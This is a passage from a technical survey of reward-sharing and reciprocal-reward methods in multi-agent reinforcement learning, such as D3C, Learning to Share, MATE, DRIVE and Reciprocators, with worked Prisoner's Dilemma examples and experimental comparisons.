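Gemp and colleagues designed the method in *D3C* to reduce a game's *price of anarchy*, which measures how much a group loses when its members act selfishly. They write each agent's goal as a loss to minimise instead of a reward to maximise. The price of anarchy is then

$$\rho = \frac{\text{total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium}}{\text{lowest possible total loss}}.$$

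A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is the best outcome for the group.

In their traffic example, four drivers at first split evenly between two routes, and each journey takes 65 minutes. A new road then creates a shortcut that is faster for any single driver, whatever the others do, but when all four take it, each journey takes 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. This is Braess's paradox, in which closing a road can shorten everyone's journey.

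The size of the ratio is somewhat arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges. If each player's loss in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example is 5 minus its reward, the pair's total loss is 8 under mutual defection and 4 under mutual cooperation, so the price of anarchy is 2. If each player's loss is 10 minus its reward, the totals are 18 and 14 and the price of anarchy falls to 1.29, although the incentives are the same.

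### A local version that agents can estimate

Computing the price of anarchy requires finding both the worst equilibrium and the best outcome, which is impractical in large games. D3C agents instead consider only the short line between their current joint strategy and the one they will have after the next learning step. If $f_i$ is agent *i*'s loss after sharing, $x_i$ its strategy and $\Delta t$ the size of the step, the local price of anarchy is at most

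$$\max_i \left\{ 1 + \Delta t \, \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{d}{dt}\log f_i + \frac{\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_i \rVert^2}{\bar\mu f_i}\right)\right\}.$$

The first term inside the inner brackets is the proportional rate at which the agent's loss is rising. The second depends on how steeply the agent's loss changes with its own strategy, and it is almost zero when $\bar\mu$, a constant the user sets, is large. The bound then implies that the local price is above 1 only if some agent's loss is rising. The bound holds for small steps, up to terms of order $\Delta t^2$, if losses are positive and their slopes do not change abruptly.

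A learner's loss can rise even though the learner always moves in the direction that seems to reduce it. In the running example, suppose both players' probabilities of cooperating fall at a rate of 1. Each player's own change raises its reward at a rate of 1, but the other player's change lowers it at a rate of 3, so each player's reward falls at a rate of 2. D3C uses this fall as a signal for the players to change what they share.

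### How each agent adjusts its row

The shares form a transfer matrix $A$, applied to losses instead of rewards, and agent *i* controls row *i*. Agents start by keeping 99%. While they learn to play, each also updates its row by

$$A_i \leftarrow A_i - \eta\,\nabla_{A_i}\!\left[\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{d}{dt} f_i + \epsilon\right) - \nu \log A_{ii}\right],$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the last term penalises an agent for keeping less of its own loss. The researchers dropped the logarithm of the loss so that the rule also works with negative losses, and they set $\nu$ to zero in every game but one. An agent whose loss is falling fast enough leaves its shares alone. Otherwise it changes them.

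If both players in the running example keep a share $s$, and each follows the slope of its reward after sharing, that reward changes at a rate of $2(3-4s)$, which is negative while $s$ is above 3/4. The update lowers $s$ as long as the rate is negative. The players therefore stop lowering $s$ close to the self-interest level without computing that level, unless they reach full defection first, where the reward can fall no further.

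Exact updates need the derivatives of other agents' losses. In reinforcement learning, a D3C agent instead changes its row at random, keeps the change for a random number of training steps, and compares its average return with its return before the change. If the return has fallen, the agent moves its shares in the opposite direction. Agents must broadcast their rewards to one another, but not their policies.

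Changing the rewards can help in games where opponent shaping cannot. In one of the paper's games, player 1 chooses a number $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and loses $x_1^2 + 1/(x_2^2 + \kappa)$, and player 2's loss has the same form. With $\kappa = 0.1$, both players choose 0 and lose 10 each, although they would lose 1.9 each if both chose about 0.95. Neither player's choice affects the direction in which the other wants to move, so LOLA's opponent-shaping term is zero. If each player took on 10% of the other's loss and kept 90% of its own, both would choose about 0.48 and lose 3.2 each.

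D3C is less clearly suited to selfish owners than its decentralised design suggests. Each agent adjusts its row to keep its loss *after sharing* from rising. The researchers also tried having each agent reduce its original loss, which is closer to what an owner would want. That version solved a Prisoner's Dilemma with two players but failed with three, five and ten. The paper takes the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem to show that no mechanism can be at once efficient, budget-balanced, attractive to every participant and stable against selfish deviation. D3C guarantees only the balanced budget and aims to approximate the other three properties.

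### What D3C achieved

On the traffic network, ordinary gradient learners settled on the 80-minute journey, while D3C drivers averaged close to 65 minutes. D3C also shortened journeys on 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox. In a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma with continuous choices, selfish learning leads to a total loss 11% above the minimum, and D3C removed this gap.

The remaining games used reinforcement learning. In Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two prey around a table. When it catches up with one, that prey can escape only if the other moves out of the way. A prey loses 0.01 reward for moving and 1 for being next to the predator. D3C agents came to give weight to each other's reward and approached the highest possible total reward.

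In the Coin Game, D3C agents also performed nearly as well as agents trained on the group's total reward, but their cooperation was unsteady. In one run, they learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins as their shares became more selfish, and then cooperated again. Such swings occurred under various settings.

In five-player Cleanup, D3C raised the total and individual rewards above those of ordinary learners. Agents trained on the total reward always ended up with two cleaners who earned nothing and three harvesters. D3C agents took turns, and all earned something.

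### Learning to Share

*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) lets agents change their shares at every step. The agents form a network, and each agent's reward depends only on its own actions and those of its neighbours, so agents share only with neighbours.

Each agent has two policies. The *high-level policy* takes the current situation as input and sets the fraction of the agent's reward that goes to each neighbour. The *low-level policy* takes as input the same situation and the fractions the neighbours offer, then selects an action to maximise the agent's reward after sharing. Training alternates between the two policies.

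The low-level policy aims to maximize the agent's own reward, while the high-level policy aims to maximize the total reward of the whole network. Sharing leaves that total unchanged, so the agents can estimate it by adding up their expected rewards after sharing. Optimizing the total makes the method suitable for an operator who owns every agent, such as a city that controls its traffic lights. However, the method gives a self-interested owner no reason to adopt a high-level policy that may give away the agent's reward for the good of others.

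In the smallest experiment, two agents stand near the middle of a corridor with a goal between them and another at each end. Reaching a goal earns 1 and each move costs 0.01. Both agents prefer the middle goal because it is nearer, but if both go there, only one, chosen at random, gets the reward. Ordinary learners went for the middle and averaged about 0.5. Learning to Share quickly came close to the maximum of 1 by having one agent give all its reward to the other at first. A selfish owner would want its agent to be the recipient.

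The larger experiments compared learned shares with fixed shares and with the same low-level learner without sharing:

| | No sharing | Fixed shares | Learned shares | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle: average reward per step | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Grid of 36 junctions: red lights per vehicle at each junction | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 33 junctions in Shenzhen: the same measure | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

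In Jungle, 20 agents look for 12 pieces of food. Eating earns a reward of 1, while attacking another agent earns 2 and reduces the victim's reward by 4. Yi and colleagues think fixed shares helped little because each agent's neighbours kept changing. LIO averaged 0.00, which they think is partly because agents could not tell one another apart.

On the grid, most junctions kept less of their own reward during the two rush hours, and least during the heavier one. Junctions at the edge also learned to keep different shares than those in the middle. A single fixed proportion cannot vary by time or junction.

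Yi and colleagues simplify the learning by ignoring how an agent's shares change its neighbours' next update, because calculating this effect takes a lot of computation. LIO is built around a similar calculation. Learning to Share can omit it partly because the low-level policies take the offered shares as input and can respond immediately.

### Letting each agent choose its own share

*Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) also uses two policies, but both serve the individual agent. Every 96 episodes, the second policy chooses how to divide the agent's reward among the agent, its team and the whole group. It learns from the agent's own average reward after sharing.

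The shared reward goes into pots, and each agent receives a part of a pot in proportion to the *fraction* of its reward that it put in. If agent *i* puts in a fraction $\omega_i$ of its reward $R_i$, its net gain from the group's pot is

$$\omega_i\,(\bar R - R_i),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward of all agents, weighted by their fractions. An agent that puts in nothing gets nothing back. A cleaner that earns little does well by putting in everything, while a harvester that earns more than average loses by taking part, unless its contribution keeps the cleaner at work. The harvester's second policy has to discover that longer-term benefit.

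Six agents in three teams of two played Cleanup, starting with all rewards shared across the group. Agents that adjusted their shares earned 34.2% more than agents that kept the original arrangement. Agents that always shared only with their teammate earned slightly more than those that adjusted, but their earnings were less equal. Tilbury and Radke then trained new agents with the learned shares fixed from the start, and these agents earned the most. Much of the benefit therefore came from the sizes of the learned shares, which differed from agent to agent, and the group did not need to keep adjusting them.

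### Swapping shares one for one

An agent can also acquire a stake in another's reward by trading. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues borrow this idea from the stock market in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023). Each agent starts with all the shares in its own reward. Two agents can swap equal proportions, so an agent that acquires 10% of its partner's reward gives up 10% of its own. Shares have no price because the rules treat them all as equally valuable.

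They tested several arrangements in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Christoffersen and colleagues used, where mutual cooperation gives the pair −2 per round and mutual defection gives −4:

| Arrangement | Joint reward per round |
|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| The program divides all rewards equally | −2 |
| Agents choose at every step whether to pool their rewards, and pooling needs both to agree | −4 |
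| Agents swap shares in blocks of 50% | −2 |
| Agents swap shares in blocks of 10% | −2 |

The option to pool rewards failed because an agent can refuse to pool in the same step that it defects. A swap of reward shares lasts until both agents agree to reverse it, so neither agent alone can take back its shares before defecting. Trading therefore commits the agents, but only within an episode, because they start each new episode with no stakes in each other's rewards.

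With the larger blocks, the agents learned slowly and fell into mutual defection before they discovered the benefits of trading. With blocks of 10%, they kept around 40% of their own shares, which seemed low enough to stop them from returning to defection. According to the formula for reward exchange, anything below two thirds would be low enough in this game, so the agents traded more than they needed to.

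Kölle and colleagues also tried the small two-player Cleanup map from the LIO experiments. Before each episode, both agents stated how much of their own reward they wanted to keep, and the higher figure applied to both. One agent learned to clean and the other to harvest. Together they collected only about 11 apples, and it was unclear whether this level was stable. A one-for-one swap of shares is unequal here because the cleaner picks no apples, so its shares yield nothing. The harvester is in effect donating part of its harvest, though it still benefits if the river would otherwise stay dirty.

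### Buying a stake or buying an action

*Stochastic Market Games*, by Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, describes a *shareholder market* in which agents can buy a share in another agent's reward without giving up a share in their own. At each step, an agent can offer to sell a share in its reward or to buy a share in another's. If two offers match, the buyer receives a fixed dividend from the seller's later rewards, whatever the buyer does. Shares can also have a price, but the researchers argue that agents with a lot to gain will give them away.

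In their *action market*, agents buy specific actions from each other instead. An agent names an action it wants another agent to take, and pays a set price if the other takes it at that step. This works like a contract for a single action. The program enforces payment in both markets. By default, an agent pays what it owes only out of positive rewards, so some debts may remain unpaid when an episode ends.

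In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Q-learners with an action market settled into mutual cooperation after about 500 steps, while those without one usually ended up defecting. But the market worked only with a negative price (−1.9), which meant that an agent that took the named action paid the agent that had named it. This penalises defection if agents name defection, but an agent could also name cooperation and collect payment from a cooperator. The payoffs alone therefore do not explain why cooperation lasted, and the result is weak evidence that agents will buy good behaviour from each other.

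Markets have a larger role in the two larger games, Refinery and Smartfactory. In Refinery, some agents can eat a raw resource for a reward of 0.02, or refine it so that another agent can eat it for 5. Refining earns nothing directly, but a refiner that received more than 0.4% of the consumer's reward would do better by refining. In Smartfactory, agents compete for machines that are unavailable for eight steps after each visit, and finishing a task earns 5 for high-priority agents and 1 for the rest.

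Schmid and colleagues tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. In every setting, one of the two markets produced the highest total reward, and agents without a market never did better than the selfish outcome. Higher prices and dividends gave low-priority agents a larger part of the total. They also made the group less efficient in the shareholder market but had little effect on efficiency in the action market.

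### Why a stake is hard to price

In the running example, a stake of one third of A's reward is just enough to make B cooperate, and it leaves A with 8/3 and B with 4/3 instead of 1 each. B will pay at most 1/3 for the stake, and A would pay B up to 5/3 to take it. Every price in between leaves both better off, so the agents still have to bargain over how to split the joint gain of 2.

The price only determines how the agents split this gain. After the purchase, B has spent the money whether or not it cooperates, so only its stake affects that choice. Buying a stake therefore has the same effect on later behaviour as receiving one of the same size as a donation, but the agents may fail to agree on a price.

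The buyer and seller may also disagree about what a stake is worth. If A expects B to keep defecting after buying a stake, A expects to give up a third of a reward of 1 and will want at least 1/3 in return. Learning agents' early experience supports this expectation, because no agent has yet responded to a stake. A donor is just as uncertain about how the recipient will respond, but can experiment without finding a buyer. Swapping stakes one for one avoids the pricing problem only when the two are worth about the same. Kölle and colleagues see fair pricing as part of the hardest challenge for their approach, and suggest a broker that sets prices and matches buyers with sellers.

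### Sharing with those who help

LASE, the method in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, sets each share by a formula. An agent compares what another agent just did with what it expected that agent to do. Let $Q_i(a)$ be agent *i*'s estimate of its future game reward after the joint action $a$, and let $\hat\pi_j$ be its prediction of agent *j*'s behaviour. The fraction of its reward that it gives to *j* is

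$$w_{ij} = \frac{Q_i(a) - \sum_{a'_j} \hat\pi_j(a'_j)\, Q_i(a_{-j}, a'_j)}{(n-1)\,\big(Q_i^{\max} - Q_i^{\min}\big)},$$

where the maximum and minimum are taken over *j*'s possible actions. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing. It needs to see what others do, but not what they earn.

In the running example, B's cooperation is worth 3 to A and its defection 0. If A expects B to cooperate with probability $q$, it gives B a fraction $1-q$ of its reward when B cooperates, so the gift shrinks as $q$ rises. When both players cooperate with the same probability and predict each other correctly, cooperating is the better choice only while $q$ is below 3/4, so they should settle there, short of full cooperation. LASE agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with milder payoffs also settled short of full cooperation, at about 0.93. The same calculation gives 0.83 for that game, so it explains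 why cooperation was incomplete better than it predicts the exact level.

In four-player Cleanup, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and received most of the gifts. Equality after gifts was 0.802, where 1 means that everyone receives the same reward, compared with 0.496 for agents trained on the group's total reward. When a LASE agent played with scripted partners, it gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that always harvested.

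Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, describe their method as reward sharing too, but no reward changes hands. With two agents, each maximises

$$u = \big(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho},$$

where $R$ stands for an agent's future rewards. Here $\rho$ is a fairness setting, not the price of anarchy. A lower $\alpha$ makes the agent more altruistic, and a lower $\rho$ makes it care more about equality.

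The Cleanup experiments used $\alpha = 0.3$, so each agent gave the other's reward more weight than its own. With those weights and $\rho = 1$, cooperating would be dominant in the running example. With the chosen $\rho = 0.2$, cooperating against a defector is worth 0.67 and defecting is worth 1, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The concern for fairness makes the agent harder to exploit but can also stop it from cooperating first.

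In a two-player version of Cleanup where half of all cleaning attempts failed, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. The pair earned 0.31 per step, while agents trained on the average of both rewards earned 0.18 and agents with inequity aversion earned 0.14. In Harvest, the figures were 0.72, 0.58 and 0.43. Wei and colleagues chose both settings by searching for values that worked well in each game.

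### Voluntary transfers and built-in preferences

A transfer is voluntary in the full sense if an agent could keep its reward and gives some away because it has learned that this pays. Few of these methods meet that standard:

| Method | Does reward change hands? | What determines the share |
|---|---|---|
| Share swaps and markets | Yes | Trades that agents learn to make for their own reward |
| Tilbury and Radke | Yes | The agent's own reward after sharing |
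| *D3C* | Yes | A built-in rule that responds to rising losses after sharing |
| Learning to Share | Yes | The total reward of the network |
| LASE | Yes | A built-in formula for unexpected help |
| Wei and colleagues | No | Preferences that the designer sets |

LASE is a borderline case. Its gifts are budget-balanced, and each agent decides alone how much to give. But under its formula, an agent rewards another for helping even if the other would have helped anyway, and the giver cannot learn to stop when its gifts achieve nothing.

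An owner might still choose a LASE agent. When one played Cleanup with three ordinary learners, its gifts led one of the learners to clean, so the LASE agent could collect apples. In the same position, an agent trained to maximise the group's total reward raised that total by a similar amount, but it did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

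## Exchanging rewards reciprocally without modelling other learners

A LIO agent chooses what to give by calculating how each reward would change what the recipient learns. In a simpler design, the designers build in a fixed rule for when agents reward or penalise one another, so the agents need no model of how the others learn. They use an ordinary learning algorithm and learn only how to play the game.

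### Asking with a token, answering with a reward or a penalty

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, introduced a rule of this kind, mutual acknowledgement token exchange (MATE). Its tokens are the ones that did better than gifts in the quantum-circuit experiments. Every token has the same fixed value $x$, usually 1. After each step of the game, the agents do the following:

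1. Each agent checks whether its game reward leaves it at least as well off as it expected. If so, it sends a token to all its neighbours, as a kind of thanks.
2. Each neighbour adds the token to its own game reward and makes the same check. If the sum is at least as good as it expected, it replies with $+x$. If not, it replies with $-x$.
3. Each agent *i* learns from the reward

$$r'_i = r_i + \max_j x_j + \min_j y_j,$$

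where $x_j$ is the token it received from agent *j* and $y_j$ is agent *j*'s reply to its own token. Either term is zero if nothing arrived. Because the rule takes the smallest reply, one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to turn the thanks into a penalty, however many others are content. Sending a token or a reply costs the sender nothing.

The check has two versions. One compares the agent's reward with its average so far in the episode. The other uses the agent's estimate $V$ of its future reward and tests whether $r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$ is at least zero. The second version can detect an improvement that has not yet produced any reward, such as a field with more apples left in it.

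An agent needs only its own observations, rewards and estimates, and the messages it receives. It does not need to see the other agents' actions or rewards, and a token reveals little about the sender's goals.

### One exchange in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose that A and B play the running example with a token of 1, use the average-reward check, and have each averaged 2 so far. A defects and B cooperates, so A earns 4 and B earns 0. A is above its average and sends a token. B is below its average and sends none. With A's token B would have 1, which is still below 2, so B replies with −1. A ends up with 3 and B with 1. The same steps give the other outcomes:

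| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now much better against a cooperator and no worse against a defector. The tokens also add to the total reward. When both players cooperate, the rewards they learn from sum to 10, while those from the game itself sum to 6.

The table holds only while each player's average reward, which is what it expects, is above 1 and no higher than 3. If both have defected for so long that they expect just 1, a reward of 1 counts as no worse than usual. They then thank each other for defecting and accept the thanks, so mutual defection pays 3 until the tokens raise their averages. Phan and colleagues chose to count an unchanged situation as an improvement so that cooperating agents would keep cooperating, but this choice can also reward agents for continuing to defect.

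This may help explain why the average-reward version ended in mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, since an average over one episode adapts quickly. The version with value estimates, which change only through training, reached about the same high total reward as the published results for LIO and LOLA.

A longer paper, *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), also reports results for the larger games, with 20 runs per method. In the Coin Game with two and four players, MATE with value estimates earned the most and had the highest share of coins collected by their owners. In a harvest game with six players, it did no better than ordinary learners. With twelve players, ordinary learners, gifting and LIO improved at first, then got worse as agents knocked each other out to take the apples,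 while the MATE agents kept up their harvest to the end of training.

### Why a fixed token stops working

Altmann and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on changing rewards, work out how large the token must be in a general Prisoner's Dilemma. Let $T$ be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. A cooperator facing a defector gets $S + x$ instead of $P$, and a defector facing a cooperator gets $T - x$ instead of $R + 2x$. Cooperating is therefore at least as good in both cases when

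$$x \geq \max\left\{P - S,\; \frac{T - R}{3}\right\}.$$

In the running example, the token must be at least 1. If every payoff becomes ten times larger, the token must be at least 10, and a token of 1 fails just as a fixed gift does. With a token of 1, an agent still does better by defecting, since it receives 39 rather than 32 against a cooperator and 10 rather than 1 against a defector.

Shrinking the payoffs causes a different problem. If they are a tenth of their original size and the players expect about 0.2, an exploited player earns 0, but receiving a token raises its total to 1. This is more than it expected, so it replies with thanks, and the defector gets a bonus instead of a penalty. Adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change the required token size, because only the gaps between payoffs matter.

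Many learning algorithms rescale an agent's returns to a standard size before using them, but this does not solve the problem, as Altmann and colleagues explain in the short version of the paper. The algorithm rescales the tokens together with the game rewards, so a token that was too small relative to the gain from defecting remains too small.

Phan and colleagues saw both kinds of failure when they varied the token's value from 0.25 to 4. In the four-player Coin Game, the group earned less than agents acting at random at every value except 1. With larger tokens, a single agent often "bribed" the others to move away and collected the coins alone. In the harvest game, values from 0.5 to 2 worked. At 4, agents with neighbours earned more by rewarding each other for doing nothing than by picking apples, so mainly the isolated agents harvested.

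In *MEDIATE*, Altmann and colleagues aimed to let agents learn the token's value, so that it need not be set in advance. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1, then adjusts it based on how much its value estimates have changed and the smallest non-zero reward it has seen. The agents exchange parts of their tokens to agree on a common value. When Kölle and colleagues tested MEDIATE in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the tokens settled at about 0.7. The agents cooperated with each other in 73% to 83% of rounds, somewhat less than with a fixed token of 1.

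### Exchanging differences instead of tokens

Altmann and colleagues' 2026 method, Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange (DRIVE), has no token to set. An agent whose situation has not worsened, by the value-estimate check, sends its neighbours the reward it just received. Neighbour *j* subtracts that number from its own recent average, $\bar r_j$, and sends back the difference:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \bar r_j - r_i.$$

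The reply is negative if the sender earned more than the neighbour usually does. The sender adds the lowest reply it received to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it gave:

$$r'_i = r_i + \min_j \Delta_{ij} - \min_j \Delta_{ji}.$$

In the running example, suppose A has been exploiting B for long enough that B's average is 0. A earns 4 and sends that number. B replies with 0 − 4 = −4, so A ends up with 0 and B with 4. The exchange has swapped the two payoffs:

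| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

With the swapped payoffs, cooperating is dominant for both players. Multiplying all the original payoffs by the same factor or adding the same constant to them changes the swapped payoffs in the same way, so cooperating stays dominant. Altmann and colleagues prove this for any Prisoner's Dilemma. They extend the result to longer games for learners that standardise their returns, which means that such a change in rewards doesn't affect their learning updates.

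The proof assumes that B's average has fallen to its lowest point, and the penalty is much weaker before then. A defector that reports its reward always ends up with its victim's average, because the reply cancels the defector's own reward. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, one defection lowers B's average only to 2.7, so A gets 2.7 instead of 3. After ten such defections, A gets 1.5. DRIVE therefore punishes sustained exploitation but barely penalizes a single defection. Altmann and colleagues intended this, since a rule that compared single rewards would also punish agents for being lucky.

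### DRIVE under changing rewards

Tests of the method used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four players, and a harvest game with twelve. Each test had 20 runs of 4,000 epochs, with ten episodes per epoch. When rewards stayed constant, DRIVE and MATE did best in the Coin and harvest games. DRIVE was slightly ahead in the four-player Coin Game, and MATE was slightly ahead in the harvest game.

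The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways:

| Change | Effect on rewards over 4,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Steady increase | Grow to five times their original size |
| Exponential decay | Shrink to about 2% of their original size |
| Steps | Start at ten times the original size and rise by one more multiple every 1,000 epochs |
| Fading wave | Rise and fall while shrinking, and almost vanish several times |

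The first three changes did not significantly affect DRIVE. Under the fading wave, its cooperation dipped whenever the rewards came close to zero, because the agents then had almost nothing to gain or lose, and recovered afterwards. MATE kept its level of cooperation only under the steady increase in the harvest game. In all other cases its cooperation fell, sometimes below that of ordinary learners. LIO withstood every change in the four-player Coin Game but did much worse in the other games. Inequity-averse agents never did better than ordinary learners in either version of the Coin Game.

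The comparison puts MATE at some disadvantage. Its token of 1 was exactly the minimum for the Prisoner's Dilemma in the experiment, so any increase in rewards made the token too small. A larger token would have left some room for rewards to increase, but Phan and colleagues' results suggest that it would have been harmful in the Coin Game.

All four changes also affected every agent equally, as the theorem requires. DRIVE compares one agent's reward directly with another's, so the rewards must be in the same units. Suppose both players in the running example always cooperate, but A measures its rewards on a scale ten times larger. A reports 30 and B reports 3. After the exchange, A has −24 and B has 57, and A would do better by defecting. A single faulty sensor could have a similar effect.

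Games with different roles raise the same difficulty, because DRIVE reacts to unequal rewards whether or not anyone has defected. In Clean Up, which the experiments did not include, a full-time cleaner picks no apples and has an average reward of 0. If a harvester picked an apple and reported its reward of 1, the cleaner would reply with −1. The harvester would then earn nothing from any apple it picked near a cleaner, even though the two had divided the work sensibly.

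The agents also have to disclose more than they do under MATE. Every request contains the sender's actual reward, and the sender can work out its neighbour's average from the reply. Competing owners may prefer a token that reveals neither.

### Repaying help and harm through the game itself

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces agents called Reciprocators, which respond in kind to what others do to them. Reciprocators do not transfer rewards, and they help or harm others only through the ordinary actions of the game.

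A Reciprocator A first estimates B's *influence* on it, $I_{B \to A}$. This is the difference between the return A expects given what B just did and the return it would expect from B's usual behaviour. It estimates its own influence on B in the same way and keeps a running balance,

$$b_t = b_{t-1} + I_{B \to A} - I_{A \to B}.$$

A positive balance means that A owes B. At each step, A receives a reward of $b_{t-1}\, I_{A \to B}$ on top of its game reward. A therefore gains by helping B when it owes B and by harming B when B owes it.

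In the running example, suppose each player usually cooperates half the time. Cooperating then gives the other player 1.5 more than expected, and defecting gives 1.5 less. If B defects while A cooperates, the balance falls to −3. In the next round, A gets an extra 4.5 for defecting and loses 4.5 for cooperating. If A then defects and B cooperates, the balance returns to zero. This resembles tit-for-tat, but A does not need anyone to tell it which action counts as cooperating.

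Zhou and colleagues ran a round robin on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. One opponent used MFOS, a shaping method that practises over many complete training runs to learn how opponents adapt. The table compares how a Reciprocator and an ordinary learner did against each opponent:

| Opponent | Reciprocator | Its opponent | Ordinary learner | Its opponent |
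|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 | −1.30 |
| MFOS | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 | −0.65 |

MFOS exploited the Reciprocator slightly and the ordinary learner very heavily. Against a Reciprocator, even a purely selfish ordinary learner ended up cooperating. In the Coin Game, a Reciprocator also led an ordinary learner to collect more of its own coins, and both earned a positive reward.

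In one representative run against an ordinary learner, the Reciprocator's rate of cooperation kept rising and falling. Zhou and colleagues explain that once the learner cooperates predictably, its actions no longer differ from what the Reciprocator expects, so they stop adding to the balance. The Reciprocator then learns mainly from the game reward and begins to exploit the learner. The learner defects more, its actions again differ from what the Reciprocator expects, and the cycle restarts. LASE's gifts shrink for the same reason when help becomes routine.

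Reciprocators also need a lot of information. In the experiments, every agent saw the full state and everyone's actions and rewards. The experiments tested agents only in pairs, with the weight of the extra reward set by hand.

### An agent that takes and never gives

MATE and DRIVE assume that every agent follows the protocol, reports honestly, and treats what it receives from other agents as equal to reward from the game. An agent's owner who cares only about game reward has little reason to accept this equal treatment, because a MATE token has no value outside the learning algorithm.

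Suppose that A follows MATE in the running example, while B accepts A's tokens but never sends a token or a reply. If A's average is again 2, the payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A keeps its original payoffs and learns to defect. B is indifferent between its two actions, and once A defects, B gets 1 whatever it does. If both follow the protocol and cooperate, each gets 5. Taking rewards without giving any is therefore a poor choice for B, but only because sending tokens doesn't reduce the sender's own reward. If tokens and replies were deducted from the sender's reward, mutual cooperation would bring each player 3, and B could get 4 by defecting and staying silent.

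Phan and colleagues tested something close to this by having one agent break the rules in one of three ways:

- It left the protocol entirely and learned only from its game reward.
- It sent no tokens, but answered those it received and kept them as reward.
- It sent tokens but ignored the replies, and so avoided every penalty.

In the four-player Coin Game, all three deviations reduced the group's reward, though it stayed above that of ordinary learners. Leaving the protocol reduced it most. With twelve harvesters, none of the deviations made a visible difference. One agent is a much smaller part of that group, and agents there exchange tokens only with those they can see.

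MATE was also fairly robust to lost messages. In the harvest game, losses had little effect until they exceeded 40%, but in the Coin Game, cooperation was already lower at 10%.

The results show how the deviations affected the group, but not whether the deviating agent earned more than it would have by complying, which its owner would want to know. None of the three deviations involved false replies. An agent that answered every token with a penalty would lower all its neighbours' rewards without lowering its own, and could use those penalties to train them.

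Under DRIVE, breaking the rules is more directly profitable. A defector that does not report its reward gets no reply, so it keeps the full 4 and its victim is left with 0. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage because it loses the benefits of the exchange. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, DRIVE adds nothing to the payoff for mutual cooperation, so a defector loses nothing by staying silent. They accept in their appendix that no scheme built on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never sends requests.

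An agent can also gain by sending false replies if the differences are real transfers. When both players cooperate, B should reply with 3 − 3 = 0. If B pretends that its average is 0, it replies with −3 and ends up with 6, while A ends up with 0. In a larger group, one dishonest agent can impose this penalty on every agent that reports to it, because each sender applies the lowest reply it receives.

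Altmann and colleagues did not run experiments with agents that break the protocol, but their analysis shows that larger groups can tolerate some missing replies. A defector that reports its reward is still penalised as long as at least one harmed neighbour replies honestly. Group size does not help if the defector does not report its reward. A Reciprocator can still respond to such a defector, because it relies on the harm it observes and retaliates through its own moves.

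## Testing whether the cooperation is real, stable and fair

Most experiments on reward sharing mainly report that the group's total reward rose. That figure can mislead, because ordinary learners might have done as well with better settings, or the gains might disappear when agents stop sharing rewards or an unfamiliar agent joins. A higher total can also leave some agents, or people outside the group, worse off.

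### Tune the selfish baseline

A method looks good if the selfish learners it is compared with are weak. The clearest dispute about this concerns the small two-player version of Clean Up on which Yang and colleagues tested LIO. Their comparison agents collected far fewer apples than the LIO agents. The comparison agents used actor-critic learning, a standard method in which an agent learns both a policy and an estimate of its expected reward.

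In *D3C*, Gemp and colleagues ran their own actor-critic learners on this version of the game and found the opposite. Ordinary learners, which used their software's default settings, came close to the best possible total, and so did D3C agents. Gemp and colleagues concluded that the game does not distinguish D3C from LIO.

Both findings may be correct, because the two papers used different ordinary learners. Yang and colleagues' learners had extra actions for giving away their own reward, so they had more to learn and lost reward whenever they tried a gift by chance. Gemp and colleagues' learners had no such actions. Neither paper settles the matter, because Yang and colleagues did not report a plain actor-critic learner on this map and Gemp and colleagues did not rerun LIO. LIO agents need access to each other's policies, which did not fit Gemp and colleagues' decentralised code, so the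 team suggests comparing the final levels of the two papers' learning curves instead.

Selfish agents plausibly do well here because the apples grow back quickly and, with only two agents, one that cleans can expect to pick a good part of the apples its cleaning produces. LIO's result on this map therefore shows that its agents can divide the work, but not that they needed incentives to do so. The Escape Room results are better evidence that incentives were needed, because learners without gift actions also failed there.

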